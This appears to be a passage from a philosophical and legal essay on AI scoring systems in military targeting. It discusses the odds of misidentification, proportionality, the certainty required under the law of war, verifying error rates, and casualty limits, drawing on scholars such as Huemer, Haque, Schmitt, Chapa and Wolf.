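On average, one of the ten figures will be a civilian. There is a 35 per cent chance that none is, and a 26 per cent chance that two or more are. With fifty strikes, the average is five. An officer who plans all fifty in advance can be almost certain that at least one civilian will die, so he is nearly in the position of the soldier facing the hooded men.

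Greater accuracy delays this near-certainty but does not remove it. If each figure targeted is 99 per cent likely to be a gunman, the chance that at least one is a civilian is 39 per cent over fifty strikes and over 99 per cent over five hundred. Any army that strikes often enough on less than certain evidence will almost surely kill someone it has misidentified. This near-certainty cannot be enough to condemn the army's policy, unless every long war is impermissible however careful the soldiers are.

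The chance of at least one error is also a poor guide because errors in a scoring system are unlikely to be independent. One flaw can affect many people, as when a system gives higher scores to everyone who has fled a bombardment. In an extreme case, there is a 90 per cent chance that all ten people are gunmen and a 10 per cent chance that all ten are civilians.

| | Chance that each man is a civilian | Average number of civilians killed | Chance of killing at least one |
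|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hooded men, exactly one captive | 10% | 1 | 100% |
| Ten figures on ten days, independent errors | 10% | 1 | 65% |
| Ten figures, all gunmen or all civilians | 10% | 1 | 10% |

The last arrangement has by far the lowest chance of any civilian death, but if the army is unlucky, it kills ten civilians. Each man's risk and the average number of deaths are the same in all three arrangements. Huemer favours the view that a 10 per cent chance of doing wrong counts a tenth as much as the certainty of doing it. If those weights add up, the three arrangements are equally bad.

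### Whether the total changes a single strike

The first nine shots make a difference on the tenth day only if the soldier has learned from them that his information was worse than he thought. Otherwise the tenth figure is 90 per cent likely to be a gunman, as the first was.

The question is hardest for people who think that intentionally killing the innocent is always wrong but allow a shot when the doubt is small enough. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate it with a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people unless he is shot. Nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose a marksman may shoot in such cases if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 10 per cent, and he faces two separate skiers with a 9 per cent chance each. He may shoot either one, but if he shoots both, there is a 17 per cent chance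 that he kills at least one innocent person, which is over the limit. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if it is right to do each of two things whether or not one does the other, it is right to do both.

The marksman could count all his shots together and stop when their combined risk reaches the limit. Huemer shows that this works badly in criminal trials. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need 99 per cent certainty in its next case, where a new jury would need only 95. In an army, a newly arrived officer could approve the same strike that an experienced colleague would have to refuse, though nothing about the target would differ, and commanders could reset the count by rotating their staff. This is a good reason to think that the combined risk does not affect whether a single strike is permissible.

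Aboodi and two co-authors (2008) reach a similar result in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*. They argue that a fixed limit on doubt avoids the paradox if the ban on killing rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the risk that he is innocent and will die, but not to the combined risk, because he does not bear it.

Huemer gives a counterexample to rules that limit the risk anyone may impose on one person. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent. A soldier can end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Since each inhabitant of the ten cities runs only a 10 per cent risk, the rule forbids shooting the brother but allows destroying the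 city.

Scoring systems raise a milder form of the same problem. At the strict threshold in the invented example, each civilian has about a 0.24 per cent chance, before the scoring, of ending up on the list. Once the system has marked a man, there is a 10 per cent chance that he is a civilian. If the limit on such risks were 5 per cent, the rule would allow a commander to adopt the list but forbid officers to strike anyone on it. A commander cannot justify a policy of strikes that his officers may not carry out, so individual objections must count when an officer is about to attack a particular man.

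The policy needs a separate justification because the commander chooses things that the officer cannot, including the threshold, the number of strikes and whether anyone checks a sample. An officer looking at Christo's file may reasonably ignore the other 999 names, but a commander who plans a thousand strikes at 90 per cent precision expects about a hundred misidentified civilians to die, in addition to the bystanders. When he sets the policy, he has to weigh all these deaths against what the strikes are likely to achieve.

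## Proportionality when the target may be a civilian

Under the law of war, the rule of proportionality requires attackers to weigh civilian deaths against what an attack is likely to achieve. Lawyers usually explain the rule with an example in which everyone accepts the target as lawful and there are civilians nearby. When a scoring system has picked the target, there is also a known chance that the target is a civilian, and it is unclear whether that chance should count in that assessment.

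### The parts of the test

Expected harm covers civilian deaths and injuries, damage to civilian objects, or any combination of these. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, notes that fighting increasingly takes place in densely populated areas, where attacks also damage infrastructure that provides essential services. If a strike on a fighter's flat will foreseeably cut off a hospital's water, the attacker has to count the expected harm to the patients as well as to the fighter's neighbours.

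The advantage must be "concrete and direct". Lawyers generally take this to mean a gain that the attacker can identify and that follows fairly closely from the attack. Killing a man who is about to fire a rocket at a town easily qualifies. Killing one junior member of a force of tens of thousands may make some difference to the war, but that difference is hard to identify.

Commentators often take "excessive" to mean that a reasonable commander would see a significant imbalance between harm and advantage. Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, restates the legal test as requiring the advantage to outweigh the harm. That is stricter than the treaty's wording, since harm could be somewhat greater than the advantage without being excessive.

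Philosophers use a moral test with a similar structure. For McMahan, an attack is proportionate only if the good it achieves outweighs the harm it does, with each given its proper moral weight. Only moral good counts, so a military advantage gained by an army fighting an unjust war may count for little or nothing. McMahan also distinguishes narrow proportionality, which concerns harm to people who are liable to some harm, from wide proportionality, which concerns harm to people who are not. Harm to a misidentified target, like harm to bystanders, falls under wide proportionality.

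Chapa quotes Haque as saying that attackers must predict the harm their attack will prevent in current or future operations, as well as the harm it may inflict on civilians. This would make the weighing easier to understand, because lives would be on both sides. It would still be difficult, because nobody can say with much confidence how many lives an army saves by killing a particular junior fighter.

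### Whether to count the target himself

The wording of the law favours leaving the misidentified target out of the proportionality assessment. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium*, the rule of proportionality applies only to incidental harm, meaning harm that occurs during an attack directed against a military objective. A strike on Christo is directed at him, so the rule of distinction protects him instead.

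There is also a moral reason to keep the possible civilian who is being targeted out of the proportionality assessment. If the chance that he is a civilian were simply weighed against the military advantage of killing him, a valuable enough target could justify striking someone who was probably innocent, which the principle of distinction rules out. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the man on the screen is the enemy's supreme commander. Killing the commander might bring a great military advantage, but the commander's importance does not make the man on the screen any more likely to be him.

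The argument for counting the target starts from the word "expected" in the proportionality rule. If the deaths an army expects from its error rate matter only under distinction, they are no longer counted once each man passes the test of distinction. A man who is 91 per cent likely to be a fighter is then treated the same as one who is 99 per cent likely, although the first is nine times as likely to be a civilian.

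Leaving the target out of the estimate of civilian harm can also be arbitrary. The hired driver at the community centre would count if the officers were attacking the crates, but not if they were attacking the people loading them, even if the officers suspected that one of the four was a civilian.

Those who don't count the target's death as part of the harm must still reduce the anticipated military advantage to reflect doubt about whether he is a fighter. If he is 90 per cent likely to be a fighter, the advantage an officer can honestly anticipate is 90 per cent of the advantage of killing a fighter. If he is 36 per cent likely to be one, it is little more than a third.

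The arguments on each side are compatible if the attacker applies two tests in order. He would first have to be certain enough that the man was a fighter, and no military gain could make up for failing that test. He would then weigh the expected harm against the military gain, counting the remaining chance that the man was a civilian as part of that harm. This goes further than the treaty clearly requires, but it is the better moral rule because it doesn't let military gain excuse too much doubt about the target, and it still counts every civilian the attacker expects to kill.

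### The expected number of deaths

Let *p* be the chance that the target is a fighter and *c* the number of bystanders the attackers expect to kill. If the strike kills the target, then

expected civilian deaths = c + (1 − p)

expected fighters killed = p.

Dividing one by the other gives the expected number of civilians killed for each fighter:

(c + 1 − p) ÷ p.

If a strike kills ten bystanders and a target who has a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter, the ratio of expected civilian deaths to expected fighter deaths is 10.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11. If the chance is 36 per cent, as it was for the people added by the looser threshold in the invented example, the ratio is 10.64 ÷ 0.36, or about 30.

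| Expected bystander deaths per strike | Civilians per fighter at p = 0.9 | Civilians per fighter at p = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 29.6 |
| 20 | 22.3 | 57.3 |

In strikes on homes, the ratio nearly triples mainly because a hundred strikes now kill 36 fighters instead of 90. With ten bystanders per strike, 1,000 bystanders die at either value of p, and the number of misidentified targets killed rises only from 10 to 64. At the lower precision, 640 of the 1,000 bystanders die in strikes that gain the army nothing because the target was himself a civilian.

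The sum assumes that p is the same for the strikes as for the list, which may be wrong. Suppose militants in hiding avoid their homes, while wrongly marked civilians sleep at home every night. Software that alerts an officer when a marked man enters his house will then find the civilians more often, so militants will make up a smaller share of the men targeted in strikes than of the men on the list.

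The sum also leaves out injuries, ruined homes and the fighter's importance. Eleven civilian deaths might be proportionate if the fighter is about to launch a missile at a crowded city, while even one might be excessive if he is a low-ranking fighter in the last hour of a war. Many lawyers therefore reject any fixed ratio, and some reject putting civilian lives and military advantage on a single scale.

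Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection will decline if states treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly argues that turning complex, context-dependent assessments into numerical thresholds can steer commanders towards the machine's choices.

These are good reasons not to let a ratio decide whether to strike, but an officer still needs the calculation. If he doesn't know whether a strike would kill 11 civilians per fighter or 30, he cannot judge whether the harm is excessive, however experienced he is. Some options can also be compared without putting civilian harm and military gain on a common scale. If waiting until the man leaves his house would reduce the expected bystander deaths from ten to one, with the same chance of killing him,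 the army would achieve the same gain with about 1.1 expected civilian deaths instead of 10.1.

A commander can sometimes judge proportionality without numbers. Chapa gives an example from the 9/11 Commission's report. In 1998, President Clinton considered a missile strike on a tannery owned by Osama bin Laden, but took it off the target list because he saw little point in killing uninvolved people without doing bin Laden significant harm. The expected advantage was so small that Clinton did not need to work out how many deaths would be too many.

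### Judging by the evidence

If a strike has a 90 per cent chance of killing a fighter and will also kill ten civilian bystanders, it will kill either one fighter and ten civilians or eleven civilians and no fighter. In the second case the army gains nothing, so the harm is excessive in fact, even if the officer weighed everything correctly beforehand.

Chapa, who works for the US Department of the Air Force but writes in a personal capacity, describes this difference in the philosopher Derek Parfit's terms. An act is permissible in the evidence-relative sense if the agent's evidence supports it, and in the fact-relative sense if the actual facts support it. Chapa imagines a commander who believes that plan A will kill ten noncombatants and plan B a hundred, and that the objective justifies ten deaths but not a hundred. He chooses A, but for reasons he could not have anticipated, A kills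 a hundred, and B would have killed ten. His choice was permissible in the evidence-relative sense but not in the fact-relative sense.

The legal rule is evidence-relative because a rule can guide a commander only if it depends on what he can find out. But plan A kills the same people whatever his evidence was. Chapa answers that armies can change the evidence. A commander can do little to improve what he knows at the moment of decision, but his army has had years to prepare. Chapa concludes that the army has a moral obligation to make his predictions as accurate as it feasibly can, because commanders who predict harm better will cause less of it.

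Chapa compares AI with bombing. Engineers measure bombing precision by the radius of the circle within which half the bombs fall. That radius was roughly 1,200 feet for American bombers in the Second World War, and laser guidance had reduced it to about 25 feet by the war in Southeast Asia. Half the bombs still fall outside the circle, so commanders need to know when a bomb is likely to miss and where it might land. Chapa argues that they likewise need to know when a deep learning system is likely to be wrong. He recommends using systems whose workings users can follow and teaching commanders how neural networks operate, because someone can become skilled at using such a tool without learning to recognise its failures.

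The obligation Chapa describes would stop an army from benefiting by never checking its scores. However, his remedies suit scoring systems less well than bombs. Test drops can establish a bomb's precision, which doesn't depend much on where people live, but the precision of a target list can change when people move. An officer could understand neural networks thoroughly and still not know a list's current precision unless somebody had checked a recent sample.

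The estimate of bystanders has the same weakness. If staff use ten-year-old census figures for a district full of displaced families, *c* will be wrong, and training the staff in AI will not correct it.

### How far experts agree

Even with perfect estimates, two commanders might disagree about whether the harm was excessive. To test how much people disagree, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in law or in the philosophy of morality and war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 US citizens. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

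The researchers judged the answers by whether experts agreed, whether the answers responded to the factors that ought to matter, and whether they resisted biases. Academics and officers did well at responding to the relevant factors and understood the principle in the abstract, which lay people did not. But neither group reached a reasonable level of agreement among its own members.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* also reports that Americans and non-Americans differed greatly in how much they agreed among themselves, and that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said that applying the rule requires a coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths, but that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

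Two scenarios cannot show how far experts would agree about extreme cases. People who give different numbers may still all condemn killing a hundred civilians to reach one junior fighter. The finding about Israeli officers is also weak evidence about Gaza, because they were answering hypothetical questions years before October 2023, under no pressure to produce more targets.

The result fits with earlier and later work. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment on targeted killings with 331 lawyers and legal academics, also found that relevant facts affect judgements of proportionality. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) describes newer survey experiments by Julia Elad-Strenger, Statman and Thomas Kessler, which suggest that people's politics affects how many civilian deaths they will tolerate. People who accept the same facts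 and the same rule may therefore still disagree about whether an attack is proportionate.

Amichai Cohen, who directs a security programme at the institute, concludes that the rule should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards. This is sensible, because outsiders can check whether staff counted the people in a house more easily than they can judge whether 12 deaths were too many. But even after a careful process, someone still has to make that judgement. De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan argue in *In Bello Proportionality* that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance, and then turn to virtue ethics. A commander of good character would presumably try harder to spare civilians, but commanders of equally good character might still disagree about how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

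### Preset casualty limits

This disagreement is the best argument for a civilian casualty limit. Without one, whether a family lives may depend on which officer is on duty. A limit also lets senior commanders keep control of the strikes likely to kill the most civilians.

The American armed forces used such limits for years. A commander could approve a strike if the expected civilian deaths were below the limit, and otherwise had to ask someone more senior. The limit was reportedly 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and in some later operations it was zero. Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, explains that the limits were meant to settle who had to make the decision, not how much harm was lawful. The Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018.

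On Corn's account, an officer whose strike falls below the limit still has to ask whether the deaths would be excessive. In practice he may stop asking, because once a superior has set a limit of 15, an estimate of 14 can look acceptable before anyone has considered what the strike would achieve. A single limit also can't be right for every target below a given rank, since the proportionality rule compares harm with advantage, and the advantage varies. If A. described the practice in Gaza correctly, the reported limits of 15 or 20 bystanders for a junior militant replaced the legal test, because nobody weighed individual cases. The army says it assesses each target individually.

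A less familiar problem is that a limit on bystander deaths does not adjust for doubt about the target. If each strike is expected to kill 20 bystanders, about 22 civilians are expected to die per fighter killed at 90 per cent precision and 57 at 36 per cent, yet the strikes comply with a limit of 20 in both cases. If lowering the threshold reduced precision from 90 to 36 per cent, the army would have to cut the limit to about 7 to keep the ratio at 22. B. remembered both the threshold and the limit changing during the war, but nothing in the officers' accounts suggests that anyone adjusted one to compensate for the other.

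A more defensible limit would fall as the target became less certain or less important, and would determine only who must approve the strike. It would be somewhat less simple, but it would preserve control by senior officers, which is most of what defenders of limits want.

### One strike or the whole campaign

According to EJIL: Talk!, the proportionality rule requires attackers to weigh the harm expected from a specific attack. When they ratified the protocol, several states, including the United Kingdom, declared that the military advantage is that of the attack as a whole, not only of isolated parts of it. How much fighting counts as one attack is therefore debatable.

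There are good reasons to consider strikes together, because one may bring no advantage without another. Suppose an army wants to cut off a town that the enemy supplies over two bridges. Destroying only one bridge would achieve nothing, so any civilian death it caused would be excessive, but destroying both might end the siege of a nearby city.

Considering many strikes together can also count against a single strike. If an enemy force can replace its junior men within weeks, killing the thousandth may achieve much less than killing the first, while just as many bystanders are in his house. An officer who looks at one file at a time will not notice this drop in military value.

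Combining the two views is dangerous because almost any strike would then count as proportionate. A commander could say that each strike kills only ten civilians, and that its advantage is its contribution to destroying the enemy's army and winning the war. If he counts the advantage of the campaign, he has to count its civilian deaths too. A thousand strikes at 90 per cent precision, each killing ten bystanders, would kill about 10,100 civilians and 900 fighters. Those 900 are 3 per cent of the enemy force in the invented territory with 30,000 fighters, and he would have to explain how losing them would defeat it.

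Just war theory has a separate proportionality principle for the decision to go to war. A threshold or casualty limit is narrower in scope than that decision but broader than a single attack, so the commander who sets one has to justify the total expected harm. The legal proportionality rule should still apply to each attack, because a successful campaign does not excuse a pointless strike.

### Software that advises on proportionality

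Some researchers want software to help judge proportionality. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022) presents a model that compares the incidental harm expected from an attack with the expected military advantage. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers propose a framework for building distinction, proportionality and precautions into military AI, organised around the steps commanders already follow when choosing targets. Software that helps with legal judgments may already be in use. The Decoder, relaying a Guardian report, says that the Palantir system used in the Iran war applies automated reasoning to the legal grounds for a strike.

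Software that weighs civilian deaths against military advantage has no agreed coefficient for comparing them. If programmers write the weighing as a formula, one of them has to decide how many civilian deaths a given advantage can justify. If they train a model on experts' answers, it will at best learn something like an average, because the experts disagree. Either way, somebody has made a moral choice before the officer sees the recommendation, much as somebody chose the confidence threshold before he saw the target's name.

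Simulations do not avoid this. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a human operator and an AI adviser who assess proportionality together. The simulation starts with a lawful balance, but when the surroundings become very uncertain, the military advantage falls below zero while the expected civilian harm stays high. This result is largely a product of the model rather than a finding about war, because the model makes military advantage depend partly on how much authority has passed between the human and the machine, which is not part of the legal test.

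Tests of language models can fail to measure whether a model can weigh civilian harm against military advantage. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of military test questions for such models, includes one about a target whose destruction will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can answer correctly by recalling this rule, without judging whether 15 casualties would be excessive for that advantage.

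Gunneflo and Noll, in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, think that AI suits proportionality all too well, because both rely on cost-benefit analysis and encourage people to quantify the world. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, fear that such systems may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. These objections are stronger against software that gives an officer a verdict that a strike is proportionate than against software that estimates how many people are in a building, or compares the expected deaths from a strike tonight with those from a strike tomorrow. An officer can later check such estimates against what happened, but even an exact count of the dead would not show whether a verdict of "not excessive" was right, because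 it would not show how many deaths the target was worth.

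## How certain an attacker must be, and whether statistics can supply that certainty

An officer who weighs bystanders' deaths against the gain from killing a fighter has already accepted that his target is a fighter. Under article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Taken literally, this rule would forbid a strike on anyone whose status was less than certain, and states have never fought that way.

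### Doubt in the law of war

The drafters did not specify how much doubt should rule out an attack. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, describe two amendments that would have made the rule clearer. Australia proposed treating a person as a civilian until someone established his status. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed doing so until there were reasonable grounds to suppose he was about to commit a hostile act. The delegates rejected both amendments.

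Governments and experts have since filled the gap in different ways. The British military manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial", and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the standard depends on the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do. An expert manual on air warfare defines the relevant doubt as doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back, which is close to circular. Schmitt and Schauss find agreement only that nobody may attack on mere speculation.

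The Pentagon reversed its earlier position in the July 2023 revision of its Law of War Manual, which requires commanders to presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates that he is a military objective. Michael Meier, a legal adviser to the US Army, quotes one of the manual's examples in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). A person's age and sex may be relevant, but being a "military-aged male" is not enough on its own to make him a target. Under this rule, the army in the Airwars story could not attack the four people loading crates just because software had classified them as men of military age.

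The earlier manual warned that fighters might exploit a presumption by hiding among civilians. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) likewise argues that the change could endanger civilians and warfighters alike. Meier thinks the change only describes what American forces already did, and that no serious commentator believes the slightest doubt rules out an attack. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, considers the changes significant but confusing to put into practice.

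The change settles less about scoring systems than either side suggests. A score of seven is information, and it may well "indicate" that Christo is a soldier. The presumption gives the officer a starting point but doesn't specify how much evidence he needs to overcome it. The revision also added a section on verifying targets. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that the section gives examples of common precautions. She added that the law still allows commanders to act "at the speed of relevance".

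Such rules also need people to apply them. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon under Hegseth had removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams meant to limit harm to civilians.

### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

Armies often adopt stricter standards as policy. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American soldiers had to make a "positive identification", which their rules defined as reasonable certainty that the proposed target was legitimate. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active fighting. Attackers had to be nearly certain of the target's identity and that the strike would not harm non-combatants. Schmitt and Schauss stress that neither phrase states a legal requirement.

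Neither "reasonable certainty" nor "near certainty" has a numerical threshold. One officer might call a 90 per cent chance reasonable certainty, and another might say the same of 70 per cent. A 90 per cent chance is hard to call near certainty, because an attacker who was wrong about one target in ten would not normally say he was nearly certain of each.

A demanding phrase also does not guarantee good results. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017, and found that one in five had killed civilians. According to Just Security, this was more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of the dead were near a genuine target, so the figure does not measure how often the coalition misidentified targets. But the journalists thought many died because flawed or outdated intelligence led the coalition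 to mistake civilians for combatants.

### A sliding standard or a fixed minimum

Schmitt and Schauss think the required certainty should vary with the stakes. The more valuable the target, the more doubt an attacker may accept. They express this as a comparison:

value of the desired effect × chance of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × chance of causing it.

The chance of achieving the effect has three parts: the chance that the attackers have the right man, the chance that the strike kills him, and how closely his death is linked to what they want to achieve. If another commander would replace him within a day, the link is weak. The chance of unintended harm is the chance that he is a civilian times the chance that the strike kills him. A bomb is equally likely to kill a man whoever he is, so that factor cancels out. Let *p* be the chance that he is a fighter, *n* the strength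 of the link, *V* the value of the effect and *H* the harm of killing a civilian. The strike is then lawful if

p × n × V > (1 − p) × H.

Suppose, with invented values, that *H* is 10. For a junior fighter whom the enemy can easily replace, *V* might be 5 and *n* 0.4, so the attackers would need a *p* above 83 per cent. For a senior commander, *V* might be 200 and *n* 0.5, so *p* would need to exceed only 9 per cent, and the attackers could strike a man who was 90 per cent likely to be a civilian.

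Haque objects to this kind of result. He argues that balancing approaches ignore the moral difference between killing someone and letting someone die, and so would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably, or almost certainly, civilians. Schmitt and Schauss call their ideas tentative and insist that nobody should apply their formulas mechanically. They also accept the ban on speculative attacks. But a 10 per cent chance based on good intelligence is not speculation, and they say that a valuable target may justify a "significant likelihood of misidentification".

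At a minimum, Haque would always require a soldier to reasonably believe that a person is a combatant before intentionally killing them. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise his later book, the evidence for that belief must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be substantial enough to justify forming a belief at all. A soldier who has heard one rumour that a man is a fighter, and nothing to the contrary, meets the first condition but probably not the second.

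Haque's standard also varies above the minimum. A soldier watching three armed men needs only reasonable belief if they are about to attack many more than three people. He needs more confidence if they threaten a similar number, and more still if they pose no immediate threat. Soldiers must also take whatever risks are necessary to reach the required certainty, or hold their fire.

*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that reliance on belief causes conceptual and practical problems. It proposes a preponderance of the evidence standard instead, under which the attacker would need to find it more likely than not that the target was a combatant. The article also rejects Haque's further increase above the minimum, partly because the increase double-counts the difference between killing and letting die, and partly because soldiers have special duties to one another.

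A preponderance standard would be easier to apply to a score, but it would allow an army to kill 49 civilians for every 51 fighters it attacked, not counting bystanders. That is very weak protection for people who pose no immediate threat. Even so, it would rule out strikes on the 8,432 people added by the looser threshold in the invented example, since only 36 per cent of them are fighters.

Haque agrees with Schmitt and Schauss that an attacker needs more certainty before attacking a suspected junior member of an armed group than a suspected commander. Haque thinks that killing a member who does only minor administrative work might require near-certainty. Abraham's sources described the reverse in Gaza, where suspected junior militants received the least checking. The officer who said that junior militants were not worth the staff time had a point about their low military value, but on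 either theory that is a reason not to attack a man whose status is in doubt.

### Verifying a scoring system

Wolf argues that when an army uses a scoring system, its duty to verify targets under article 57(2)(a)(i) begins long before an analyst opens a file. The duty covers every stage at which the army can introduce an error, including choosing the method, choosing the features the software looks for, and locating the target. Careful work at one stage doesn't make up for carelessness at another. During the Kosovo war, for example, NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken it for another building.

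Wolf's most useful distinction is between the facts that make someone a lawful target and the proxies an army uses to find him. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a militant makes it somewhat more likely that a man is a fighter, but does not make him one. Several weak proxies may together strongly indicate that someone is a target. In Wolf's example, someone with all ten of a set of features has a 90 per cent chance of being a target, and someone with nine might have an 80 or 75 per cent chance, depending on which is missing.

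Requiring every feature can cause the army to miss many targets. Wolf imagines a system in which 99 per cent of the people who show every feature are targets, but only half of all targets show every feature. The commander then has to decide how many missed fighters to accept in order to wrongly mark fewer civilians.

To decide this, the attacker has to know the error rate, and Wolf lists measuring it as the first precaution. Wolf calls it the rate of false positives, though examples such as "two out of ten potential targets" describe the share of marked people who are civilians. Tests before a war cannot measure it reliably. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, point out that it is almost impossible to assemble data that capture every aspect of a battlefield, and that simulations cannot fully reproduce one. They also note that Maven started as a video analysis tool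 and later gained targeting functions, which a legal review of the original tool would not have covered.

In Wolf's account, a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. Halving the error rate saves many people if two in ten marked people are civilians, and far fewer if only one in a hundred is. A measure that delays operations by a week might therefore be compulsory in the first case and optional in the second. An army would struggle to justify not measuring the error rate, because without it nobody can work out which other precautions are feasible, and checking a few hundred names takes little effort compared with carrying out thousands of air strikes.

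Wolf also distinguishes two ways a human can review the software's result. The reviewer can look at the data the software used and judge whether the result seems right, or he can check a feature the software has not used, which gives him a better chance of catching its mistakes. The reported check that a Lavender target was male is of the second kind, but it is nearly useless.

Wolf's weighing can excuse an army from a burdensome check, but it can't supply certainty the army lacks. He assumes that an attack would meet the minimum standards of distinction even without the extra precaution. If the translator is unavailable and nothing else shows who Christo is, the officers have a good reason not to consult the translator but still no good reason to kill Christo.

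### How many spared fighters one civilian outweighs

Lazar holds that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was that the person was innocent. This view began as part of an argument about war, in which Lazar (2015) uses it to explain why killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, even though some soldiers are innocent too. An attacker who kills an innocent soldier usually had some reason to think the soldier might be liable. An attacker who kills a civilian usually had much less reason to think so, and therefore took a greater risk of killing someone innocent.

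The argument gives the least protection to civilians who look like fighters, because killing Christo counts as a lesser wrong if he has a high score and the officer trusts it. This is tolerable as a claim about degrees of wrong, but it would be a poor reason to relax the threshold.

Benbaji (2017) argues in *The Lesser Evil Dilemma for Sparing Civilians* that risk cannot give civilians the robust protection Lazar wants. If killing a civilian is worse than killing a soldier only by some amount, saving enough soldiers could outweigh the difference. But most people think the ban on targeting civilians holds even when breaking it would save many soldiers.

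The earlier calculation used the odds of a strike to work out how much an officer valued sparing a civilian, but it can also run in reverse. If an army should be willing to spare *k* fighters to avoid killing one civilian by mistake, it may strike only when the chance that the target is a fighter is at least k ÷ (k + 1).

| Fighters the army should spare to save one civilian | Required chance that the target is a fighter |
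|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applied to targeting, his ratio requires a 91 per cent chance that the target is a fighter. Lavender's reported 90 per cent was an average. An army that applied Blackstone's ratio would set its threshold so that even the people who only just met it were 91 per cent likely to be fighters, and the average would then be higher.

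It is not obvious that a ratio for courts suits a war. A guilty man who goes free may never hurt anyone again, but a fighter whom the army spares may shoot at its soldiers the next day. How much this matters depends on the fighter. Let *h* be the number of innocent people he would kill, on average, if the army spared him, and suppose that killing an innocent person is *w* times as bad as failing to save one. Then

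k = w ÷ h.

If *w* is 2 and a junior man would kill 0.1 people on average, *k* is 20, which means the army should be willing to spare 20 such men to save one civilian, and it needs 95 per cent certainty. If the man on the screen may be about to fire a rocket that will kill ten people, *k* is 0.2 and the required certainty falls to 17 per cent. Haque's minimum would forbid shooting at that level of certainty. Anyone who would shoot anyway has to defend it as a lesser evil and accept that he is aiming at a man who is probably innocent.

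Other differences between courts and wars favour requiring more certainty in war. An accused man can answer the evidence, and a court can release him if it later discovers a mistake, whereas a strike kills its target without a hearing and may kill his family too. Many people also think that the guilty deserve punishment, so acquitting a guilty man loses something valuable even if he is harmless. A conscript does not deserve to die, so the only value in killing him is the harm it prevents.

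An army that spares a fighter tonight may also be able to watch him and strike later if the evidence improves. In that case, demanding more certainty only delays the strike, so *h* should count only the people he is likely to kill in the meantime.

### The gatecrashers

Probability may be the wrong measure of certainty, though the discussion so far has relied on it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published a case in 1977 that suggests why. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. Nobody issued tickets, and nobody saw who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator, knowing only that he was there. The chance that he did not pay is 50.1 per cent, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than false. Yet it seems unjust to make him pay. If the figures were enough, the organisers could win against all 1,000 spectators, including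 the 499 who had paid.

Even if 900 of the 1,000 spectators climbed the fence without paying, many people feel that the organisers have no case against any one of them. The same people would accept the word of a witness who was right nine times in ten. The witness must provide something besides a probability, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

Thomson thought that the figures were not evidence about this spectator in particular, because evidence against an individual should have a suitable causal connection with what he did. If the witness is right, his climbing the fence caused her to say that he climbed it. His climbing has no such connection with the number of people in the seats, except that it added one to that number.

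A targeting score is better than the crowd figures in this respect. Christo's six phone calls, his posts and his visits to the base are facts about him, and if he is a soldier, that is probably why he made some of the calls. But these facts count against him only because soldiers elsewhere behaved in similar ways. Some features also tell an officer little about the man himself. A person who changed his address because an army ordered a million people to move is in much the same position as a spectator at the rodeo.

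David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed asking instead whether the evidence would have been the same if the accused were innocent. If the spectator had paid, the witness would probably not have said that he climbed the fence, but the crowd figures would still count against him.

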